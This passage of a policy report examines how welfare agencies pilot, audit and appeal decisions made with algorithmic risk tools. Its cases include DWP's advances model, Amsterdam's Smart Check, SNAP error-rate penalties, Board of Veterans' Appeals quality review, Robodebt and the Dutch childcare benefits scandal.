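An agency can also limit early harm by letting software approve the clear cases while people decide every refusal. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something like this with advances, repayable sums that support new claimants until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that a model scores each request for fraud risk, but only staff can refuse a request. DWP typically pays the same day if neither the model nor another fraud check flags the request. Legitimate requests that the model flags typically take one day longer.

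Automatic approval risks wrongful payments. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that fraud and error came to between zero and £60 million. Losses were once much larger. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department used to require a face-to-face meeting before paying. In the first 18 months after online applications opened, it suspected fraud in 100,000 claims worth £98 million to £147 million. An agency therefore can't assume that the error rate from an unpublicized pilot will hold once people learn that payment is automatic. Capping the amount that software can approve would limit the loss.

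Automating approvals can increase wrongful grants but give caseworkers more time to prevent wrongful denials. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a year and spends half an hour on each, or 5,000 hours in all. Software approves 6,000 of them, and 2 percent of those approvals, or 120, are wrong. Caseworkers would have wrongly approved 60 of the same claims. If each wrongful grant costs $3,000, automation adds $180,000 in losses. But caseworkers can spend 75 minutes on each of the remaining 4,000 claims. If the extra time prevents 100 wrongful denials, the agency has paid $1,800 to prevent each one, which many people would think worthwhile for a benefit that covers rent.

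Claimants who receive money by mistake may later have to repay it, so the agency should consider waiving debts that its own software caused. Caseworkers may also start to treat any claim the software didn't approve as suspicious. DWP reduces this risk by mixing randomly chosen low-risk requests with the flagged ones and not telling staff which are which.

The approach doesn't transfer well to civil courts. If software automatically grants a debt buyer's request for judgment, the debtor loses.

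### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In live use, Smart Check, the welfare tool that Amsterdam's councillors examined, produced results that the city's earlier tests hadn't predicted. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that persuaded the city to run tests on its own data and share the totals.

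Smart Check gave each welfare application a score based on 15 facts about the applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject more of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

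The model learned from past investigations, which were weak training data. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, but the existing process flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

The model first ran on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged about 18 of every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, compared with 14 of every 100 Dutch citizens. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

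Another measure gave the opposite impression. Of the Dutch citizens the model flagged, 40 percent had done nothing to justify being flagged, compared with 33 percent of the flagged non-citizens. When groups differ in how often an investigation is justified, a model generally can't equalise both measures. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it saw a needless investigation as the harm.

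To correct the bias, the designers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

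From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-citizens, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one was justified barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

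Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, since three months of applications may include few wrongly flagged people in each group. The City of Amsterdam had promised in its register entry to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. But the model had replaced the old process completely, so the city had no current results from the old process for comparison. It could have obtained them by leaving a random half of applications to caseworkers.

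Accounts of why the project ended differ. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the pilot results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council. It links the council's concerns to earlier objections from the welfare clients' advisory body about bias and the use of personal data. The positive assessment is hard to reconcile with the rise in investigations and the lack of a clear gain in accuracy. On either account, the city stopped after only three months of live use.

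### The Universal Credit live test

DWP is now testing a model that helps choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff should check. These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, look for people who receive too much or too little. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select claims for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) had reported the live test by 19 November 2026. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

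A month earlier, DWP had told an MP that it used no AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records. Both statements can be true, because a case review isn't formally a fraud investigation. The difference may matter less to the person under review. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman whom the department reviewed repeatedly, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing suggests that AI selected her, but her account shows why a test should count unnecessary reviews as harm, even when staff eventually decide correctly.

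The advances model gives the best indication of what the new test might find. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis had found bias in the model by February 2024. In its 2025 assessment, which covers a full year of requests, the department treats a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Chance of referral by the model | Chance that staff then refused the advance |
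|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (compared with 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 (compared with 35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (compared with 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness (compared with no illness) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model worked badly for older applicants, whom it referred more often and with less reason. For people over 65 the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. DWP promised to retrain the model but still found minimal concern about unfair treatment.

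The nationality figures look better on DWP's measure than on Amsterdam's. If the model refers 100 UK nationals and staff refuse 30 of them, the other 70 are legitimate applicants who went through an unnecessary check. Among the same number of non-UK applicants, the model would refer 227 and staff would refuse about 66, so 161 would be checked unnecessarily. The referrals are almost equally accurate for both groups, but a non-UK national is 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred. IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, saw confidential information and was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. The disparity can still arise if other facts in the claim are associated with nationality.

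DWP couldn't test for differences by race, sex or most other legally protected characteristics, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions. A live test can reveal such differences only if someone collects the data. For the new model, the department could do this by surveying a random sample of the people the model selects and of those it doesn't.

The new test should include random case reviews, as the old system does. In the old system, staff also check randomly chosen advances without knowing the scores, so DWP could estimate that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as chance. Random reviews would allow the same comparison for the new model, and would show whether it finds people who are owed money as well as people who have received too much.

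An outside body with access to the data would be better placed than the DWP's own analysts to decide whether the test should expand. Neil Couling, then the DWP director general responsible for fraud, promised MPs that analysts who didn't run the systems would oversee the fairness work, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. But those analysts would still work for a department that has promised the Treasury savings.

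### Testing on people who didn't consent

A benefits claimant can't go to another agency to avoid a pilot, and in Dane County the case number determined whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score. Critics can fairly call this experimenting on people without their consent, often people with little money or power to object.

Defenders can answer that launching a tool everywhere is also an experiment, but on more people and without a comparison group that could reveal harm. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and his co-authors go further and argue that due process itself requires evaluation. Under the *Eldridge* test, courts consider how likely a procedure is to cause errors, and an agency that has never measured its errors can only guess at that likelihood.

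This answer is convincing when nobody knows whether the old process or the new one is better. It can't justify using a tool that did worse on closed cases, or testing one where mistakes are permanent. A night in jail can't be made up later the way a late payment can. Letting people opt out would respect their wishes, but the results could be misleading if those most likely to suffer errors opted out.

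Agencies can keep the trial and reduce the harm by telling everyone in both groups that the trial is under way and how to ask for a fresh decision. A general notice needn't reveal which facts raise a risk score. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress.

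During the pilot, a second official could check every refusal in the AI group before it takes effect. The agency should record the decision made before this check as well as the final one, or the tool will look safer than it will be once the check ends. The agency should also set aside money for compensation before the pilot starts. Back payment restores the benefit but doesn't make up for overdraft fees or a lost tenancy, and a claimant who took part involuntarily shouldn't have to sue to be compensated for those losses.

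### Pressure to expand early

Budgets can commit an agency to a tool before its trial ends. DWP has promised £14.6 billion in gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, and lists more Targeted Case Reviews among the ways to achieve them. It also aims to cut overpayments to 2.8 percent of welfare spending by 2028–29. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5 percent of spending on that benefit, or £6.7 billion, so the need to reduce them is real. But a department that has already budgeted for the savings will find it hard to accept trial results showing that it should stop using the tool.

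The return from such a model can be modest. Trendall reports that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP says its wider controls prevented much more. In July 2026, four years after the model entered use, DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, according to a parliamentary listing of *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

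Individual enthusiasm adds to the pressure. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the team's approach. More generally, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) warns that inflated savings forecasts encourage British civil servants to think over-optimism will be rewarded.

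The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* credits the department with piloting new ideas before expanding them, but says it should apply good practice more consistently. It would be useful to publish a trial's measures, number of cases and end date before it starts, and to leave any savings from the tool out of the budget until the results are in. Contracts can also help if they let the agency stop after the pilot without paying for a national system.

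## Whether monitoring finds the errors nobody reports

A tool may stay in use for years after its trial period ends. Agencies often monitor it using numbers they already collect, such as complaints, appeals and how often staff override it. All of these depend on somebody noticing a mistake.

A claimant can complain about a wrongful denial only if they realise the denial letter is wrong, know where to object and have the time to do it. People who can't read the letter well are among the least likely to complain. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the tool has improved or that complaining has become harder, for example because the agency has closed its phone line.

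Override rates are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 denials in each of two offices. In the first office, 20 are wrong, and staff reject all 20. In the second, 120 are wrong, and staff reject 20 of them. Both offices report an override rate of 2 percent, but the second has issued 100 wrongful denials. A sudden change in either measure is worth investigating, but a steady one is little help in estimating how many errors get through.

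### Random audits and holdouts

A random audit avoids the problem by fully re-examining randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone complained. The random checks that Martin and colleagues recommend draw on an earlier proposal by law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) argue that an agency adopting an AI tool should also keep a holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases that people decide without it. For example, in some cases the US Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, software that checks disability decisions for quality problems, and compare the results.

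An audit estimates how many decisions are wrong, and a holdout, a set of cases decided without the AI, shows what difference the AI makes. An agency needs both to decide whether to keep the tool. If an audit finds that 4 percent of AI-assisted decisions are wrongful denials, the agency should probably keep the tool if auditors find 6 percent in the holdout, and probably drop it if they find 2 percent. Without an audit, a holdout can show that results differ with and without the AI, but not which results are right.

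Random selection is essential. Social Security evaluated another tool, which groups similar cases together, by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho point out that the branches that volunteered may simply have had more committed managers. They also say holdouts can help when a contractor keeps its software secret, because the agency can still require the contractor to meet a standard based on the holdout results.

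Results from a holdout can be misleading if the AI has already changed how people work. Staff who have used Insight for years may look only for the problems it flags, and miss the same errors when it is off. Staff who fear for their jobs may be unusually careful with holdout cases, while enthusiasts for the tool may not be careful enough. Engstrom and Ho suggest including staff with long experience from before the AI was introduced and having teams do the reviews. A holdout also gives staff practice at deciding cases unaided, but if the tool works well, claimants in the holdout don't get its benefits. Engstrom and Ho leave open how large the holdout should be and how often to repeat it.

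### What an audit of 1,000 decisions can establish

Suppose an agency audits 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 20 wrongful denials. Its best estimate of the wrongful denial rate is 2 percent, but another random sample could contain more or fewer. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate is roughly 1.2 to 3.1 percent. Fewer than one audit in 40 would find 20 or more wrongful denials if the true rate were below that range, or 20 or fewer if it were above. For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, the range amounts to about 1,200 to 3,100 wrongful denials.

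The error rate also depends on which decisions are counted. If only 300 of the 1,000 decisions were denials, the wrongful denials make up 2 percent of all decisions but about 7 percent of denials. An agency that mainly wants to find wrongful denials should sample only denials, so that auditors don't spend time on files that can't contain one.

Auditors need a separate sample for a small group. If a group makes up 1 percent of claimants, a random sample of 1,000 decisions will include about ten of its members. If the tool wrongly denies 20 percent of the group, the auditors would expect to find two errors, and about one time in nine they would find none. If they found exactly two, the group's true error rate could still be from about 3 to 56 percent. The overall error rate would hardly reveal the problem either, because raising this group's rate from 2 to 20 percent adds less than 0.2 percentage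 points to the total.

If the agency instead drew 400 decisions from the group and found 80 errors, it could estimate the group's error rate at about 16 to 24 percent. It would have to audit about 40,000 files to get 400 such cases from a general sample. When the agency calculates the overall error rate, it must give the group's rate a weight of only 1 percent, or the extra cases will distort the result.

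This works only if the agency knows which group to sample, and complaints can help identify it. They can't show how common an error is, but three similar complaints from people with seasonal jobs would be a good reason to review several hundred seasonal workers' files.

### When an old audit stops being true

An audit describes the claims, rules and software of the period it covers, so its findings may not hold when these change. A factory closure can bring in hundreds of claims from people with severance pay, which the tool may rarely have handled. Legislators can change a work requirement, or the supplier can replace the model. People can also learn what triggers a fraud flag and avoid doing it.

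A continuing holdout helps identify why errors rise, because the cases decided with and without AI face the same economy and the same law. If errors rise in both groups, the likely cause is a change in the claims or the rules. If they rise only in the AI-assisted cases, the agency should suspect the tool. Without a holdout, an agency would have to guess why its error rate went up.

The definition of an error can change too. In 2022 officials began counting the whole benefit as an overpayment in SNAP cases with certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and had received the right amount. The change helped push up that year's error rates, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, an explainer from CBPP, a Washington think tank. A state that introduced AI in 2022 and compared its error rate with the year before could have wrongly blamed the software for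 an increase caused by the new counting method.

### How officials audit SNAP

SNAP already has one of the more thorough systems of random audits in any benefits programme:

1. Each month the state draws random samples of households. Federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* require one sample of households that receive benefits and another of those the state has refused, suspended or cut off.
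2. For households with benefits, state reviewers re-examine the file, interview the household and check its circumstances against other sources.
3. They work out the correct benefit and record any difference above the tolerance.
4. Federal staff review about half of the state's cases again.
5. USDA combines the state and federal findings statistically to estimate each state's payment error rate, and publishes the rates every June.

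States must correct the individual mistakes as well as report them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. A state must also write a corrective action plan if its error rate reaches 6 percent or it completes less than 98 percent of its required reviews. Without the second condition, a state could lower its error rate by leaving difficult cases unfinished.

The federal re-review exists because states have a stake in the result, but the system has still had serious lapses. Starting in 2015, federal officials examined how all 53 SNAP agencies conducted their reviews. They and USDA's inspector general found problems with the integrity of the process (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2021).

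The small samples also make it harder to find faults that affect few people. States review about 50,000 cases a year in total, or fewer than 1,000 per agency on average. A group that makes up 1 percent of a typical state's caseload would account for about nine of the cases reviewed.

### The penalties and the rush to buy AI

From October 2027, many states will pay a share of SNAP benefits that depends on their payment error rate. Brookings, a research institute, calculates from the fiscal 2025 rates that 35 states may have to pay: 5 percent of benefits in six states, 10 percent in 16 and 15 percent in 13. Nine states would owe nothing because their rates are below 6 percent. Six more states and Washington, DC, would owe nothing in the first year because their rates are above 13.32 percent. A state with an error rate of 13 percent would therefore pay the highest share, while one with a rate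 of 14 percent would initially pay nothing.

Nebraska would cross the threshold if its error rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point, according to CBPP (2026). Crossing it would cost $100 million for a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year. States can use their 2026 rate instead of their 2025 rate, so improvements made in time could still have helped. The states' share of administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 percent in October 2026, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Extra human reviewers therefore became more expensive for states just as the need for them grew. A Senate committee has since approved a farm bill that would delay the benefit charges.

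Several states have turned to AI to catch SNAP errors. Nevada spent about $1 million on its risk-scoring system, and the supplier, SAS, says the system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says it has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology and expects it to be fully running by early 2027, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning, Blake reports. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes these systems as untested.

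Civil liberties lawyers have asked Michigan for evidence on whether its tool, MiCARA, makes more mistakes when an application is complicated or the applicant speaks English as a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). To answer, the state would need to audit a separate sample of each kind of application.

### A simulation of AI flags

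The best argument for these purchases so far comes from a simulation by the New York University researcher Alex Chohlas-Wood. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares two ways of directing a second check that an experienced worker makes before the state pays. A risk score picks out cases that probably contain an error, but the reviewer must search for it. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay slip.

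Using official audit records, Chohlas-Wood estimated how much review each of 27 states and districts would need to get its error rate below 6 percent. Risk scores alone achieved this in 25 places, AI flags alone in 19, and the two together in 26. In the 25 places where risk scores succeeded both alone and combined with AI flags, using them alone typically cost about seven times as much.

No language model read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood created the flags by taking errors that auditors had already found, removing some at random and adding false ones. The result rests on these assumptions:

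- AI can detect errors visible in the file, such as a mistyped wage, but not income the household never mentioned.
- It flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect, and 80 percent of its flags are real.
- Reviewers take five minutes to check a flag and successfully correct 80 percent of the real errors.
- Without a flag, they take ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and succeed half the time.
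- Review labour costs $40 an hour, of which the federal government pays a quarter. The cost of building the AI is left out, as is the time spent correcting errors.
- The state chooses the most effective parts of each case to check, which it could know only with hindsight.

Much of the sevenfold gap follows from the assumptions about reviewers' speed and success. In an hour, a reviewer checks 12 flags, of which 9.6 are real, and corrects about 7.7 errors. A reviewer without flags checks six parts of cases and succeeds in three at most, even if every one of them contains an error. The gap shrinks when the assumptions favour ordinary review more:

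| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, compared with the combination |
|---|---|
| None | about 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| Checking part of a case takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Checking part of a case takes 20 minutes | 14 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80 percent of the time | 2.8 times |

The combination stayed cheaper in most places under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried. But the simulation allows ten minutes for an ordinary check, which may be too long. In the real state that Chohlas-Wood used as a rough benchmark, experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation.

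Chohlas-Wood also didn't separately vary the share of flags that are real. If only one flag in five were real, the reviewer would correct about two errors an hour instead of 7.7, and most of the households whose files they questioned would have done nothing wrong. The simulation is a good reason to test AI flags, but it can't show whether the product a state has bought works. Chohlas-Wood calls for comparing AI flags with human assessments and then piloting them, and notes that the simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials, delays or extra demands for paperwork.

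### How a better error rate can hide wrongful denials

The payment error rate also leaves out wrongful denials, so it can improve while claimants do worse. Suppose a state pays 500 households $200 each a month, or $100,000 in total, and $8,000 of that is wrong, an error rate of 8 percent. Of the $8,000, $5,000 is overpaid to 50 households with irregular earnings, which each receive $200 but should get $100.

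Now suppose an AI tool flags all 50, and the state demands more documents than they can supply and cuts them off. The state then pays out $90,000, of which $3,000 is wrong, and its error rate falls to 3.3 percent. But 50 households that should each get $100 get nothing. The state has replaced $5,000 of overpayments with $5,000 of wrongful denials, so the total dollar amount of its errors hasn't changed. Even so, it avoids the penalty, and the AI tool would probably be reported as a success.

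The second SNAP sample, of refusals and terminations, is meant to catch errors that nobody reports. Its case and procedural error rate was 23 percent in fiscal 2016, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, and about 44 percent in fiscal 2024. State rates that year ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.3 percent in Georgia, according to the agency's table, with Michigan at 49.83 percent.

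The rate also counts late letters and missing wording, so a state could improve it by fixing its templates while refusing just as many eligible people. The share of decisions that were themselves wrong, 17 percent in fiscal 2023, is more useful. A state using AI should publish that share every year next to its payment error rate, ideally with separate figures for cases the AI flagged and cases it didn't. The 2024 figures predate the fall in Arizona's caseload, so they can't show whether the state has been turning away eligible families.

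### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Even a large random sample is of little use if the auditors barely look for errors. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges hear appeals from veterans refused benefits, ran a quality review programme for years. Full-time attorneys read a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft opinions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision was issued.

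Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed cases should otherwise have resembled the rest. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this natural experiment to study nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court rejected the Board's decisions. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

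The reason seems to be how the Board used the programme. It reported the share of error-free drafts to Congress as its accuracy rate, which stayed between 91 and 95 percent for over a decade. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered that figure, so stricter review would have helped veterans but made the Board look worse. The attorneys applied a very lenient standard. When veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. David Ames, who once ran the review office and helped write the study, said the programme produced "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

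The three-quarters figure is hard to reconcile with an accuracy rate above 90 percent, though it doesn't mean that most of the Board's decisions were wrong. Veterans are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and the court often returns a decision because the Board's judge explained it badly, which doesn't prove that the veteran qualified.

The Board was still using a lenient standard in 2023. Its reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before they could tell the judge, who was free to ignore them. Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this process to lawmakers in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). She also said that the Board had lost data and that her office couldn't verify its accuracy rate for two of four years. The Board sampled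 about 300 cases a month, which it said gave a yearly margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for the Board's definition of error, which leaves out most mistakes.

These reviewers were checking human judges, but an agency auditing AI could easily repeat the mistake by counting only errors that the supplier accepts. In a better audit, reviewers would decide each case without seeing the original result, and someone outside the agency would set the standard. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues likewise conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that, in addition to good management, agencies need outside intervention and oversight by the people affected.

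Agencies have little reason to run holdouts voluntarily. Engstrom and Ho expect them to publicise successes, and suggest that Congress or the president could require holdouts, or that courts could strike down decisions made with tools that agencies never tested this way. But courts could act only if someone brought a case, and a claimant who doesn't know that software misread her pay slip is unlikely to bring one.

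## Whether appeals and error review repair the harm

An audit can show an agency how many of its decisions are wrong, but most people who receive a wrong decision have to appeal to get it corrected. Suppose an agency wrongly denies benefits to 10,000 people, 20 percent of them appeal, and 60 percent of those appeals succeed. The appeals correct 1,200 errors and leave 8,800 in place. Even if the tribunal decided every appeal correctly, 8,000 wrongful denials would remain because those people did not appeal.

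### How many disability decisions reach a British tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the benefits department, DWP, to reconsider it. Only then can they appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025:

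- Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 percent of the decisions, and DWP changed the award in 16 percent of completed reconsiderations.
- About a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, so claimants appealed 7 percent of all decisions.
- DWP gave way before the hearing in 19 percent of appeals.
- Tribunals sided with the claimant in 65 percent of the cases they heard, which overturned 3 percent of all decisions.

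If 10,000 wrongful denials followed these rates, reconsideration would correct about 320, DWP's later concessions about 130 and tribunals about 300, leaving about 9,250 uncorrected.

That is probably too pessimistic. The rates cover correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal and to win. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million decisions were wrong, but the legal charity JUSTICE found signs of many uncorrected errors. According to its report *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), 780,000 PIP reconsiderations between 2013 and 2020 left the award unchanged. Only 46 percent of those claimants appealed, although claimants won 67 percent of hearings. If even one in five of the 420,000 who did not appeal had received a wrong decision, 84,000 errors went uncorrected.

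Some people don't appeal because they fear making things worse. Disability Rights UK quotes Phillip Anderson of the MS Society, who says many people find the process so stressful that they don't challenge a decision "for fear of losing what little support they already have". Their fear is reasonable because a PIP tribunal can reduce an award as well as raise it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who couldn't even answer debt letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Those who do appeal may face a long wait. From April to June 2026, new British social security and child support appeals were 55 percent higher than a year earlier and open cases were 63 percent higher, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*.

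### How Robodebt turned yearly pay into debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government ran an automated programme, later called Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

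Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often give only a total for a longer period. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads her pay evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. If every dollar of income reduces her benefit by 50 cents, she appears to owe A$6,500. The calculation would be right for someone with steady pay all year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on Robodebt explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax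 year. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake over three-month periods.

Normally someone who claims a debt has to prove it. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment on an earlier settlement, describes how Robodebt reversed this. The system automatically sent people a letter saying that the tax office's information differed from their own and asking them to confirm or update it. If they didn't reply, or sent too few payslips or bank statements, the system treated their original reports as false. Many struggled to find documents from jobs they had left years before. The government then took money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

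### Why hundreds of rulings did not stop it

People who appealed went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at each case afresh. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and did so in four more cases that year. In all, the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal doubted a debt because of averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 others without considering the relevant law. Murphy counts about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017, two and a half years before the scheme stopped.

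Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't use them. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where the decisions would have been public, but it didn't.

The departments also had no system for learning from the rulings. The official in charge of appeals told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read a key ruling, and that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The branch had other work, but a few staff could have read the rulings on averaging and reported the pattern.

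A better filing system might not have been enough, because some officials already knew of the problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful, but officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it. An anti-corruption commission has since found that a former senior official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). In November 2019 the government conceded a public test case in the Federal Court, and the scheme ended that month.

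The government then searched its own records for averaged debts. It had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement, which added A$112 million, largely as interest on the money the government had taken. After the Royal Commission released documents about what officials had known, the court set that settlement aside and approved another A$475 million. Eligible people who had repaid money can receive a fixed A$1,750. Those who had not can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone eligible can instead seek an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrator expects to finish those payments in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

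Claimants had to register for the new compensation, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is about 29 percent of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Any money left over goes back to the government.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

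Officials chose whom to investigate in two main ways. From 2013 a risk model scored applications and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then checked the highest-scoring applications but couldn't see why the model had selected them. Separately, an anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies because it assumed, without supporting figures, that 80 percent of their clients were fraudulent. In 2014 officials classed 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven, almost all of whom had dual nationality, as fraudsters.

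An official who opened one of these files could often find something wrong, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution to the childcare bill. Under the strict reading of the law at the time, a small fault could cost the family the entire benefit. For example, parents who received €10,000 but paid €500 less than their required share might have to repay all €10,000. The official could confirm that the family had broken a rule without noticing that the model had selected the family partly because of its nationality.

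Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years because it read the law as not allowing a smaller penalty. It reversed its position in October 2019 and held that officials could consider whether the repayment was proportionate. Until then, parents could lose even after a fair hearing because the court applied the same harsh rule as the officials. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, often won at the tribunal, but their wins didn't help anyone else.

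Others gave warnings that could have led to a wider review. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 parents in the Eindhoven case, and a lawyer inside the tax administration warned that the agency was acting unlawfully. The practice continued, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The state has since paid €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and more to those who can show larger losses. A flat sum helps people before officials have calculated what each is owed. But parents had to register. Far more did so than the 26,000 originally estimated, and many waited years for a full assessment.

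### Payments during an appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York welfare recipients challenged a system that stopped their payments before giving them a full hearing. The US Supreme Court held that a hearing must come first, because someone with no other income can't wait for back payments. Recipients must receive notice with reasons and be able to speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and the decision-maker must not have taken part in the original decision. The ruling protects people already receiving welfare but not new applicants, and in *Eldridge* the Court declined to extend it to disability insurance.

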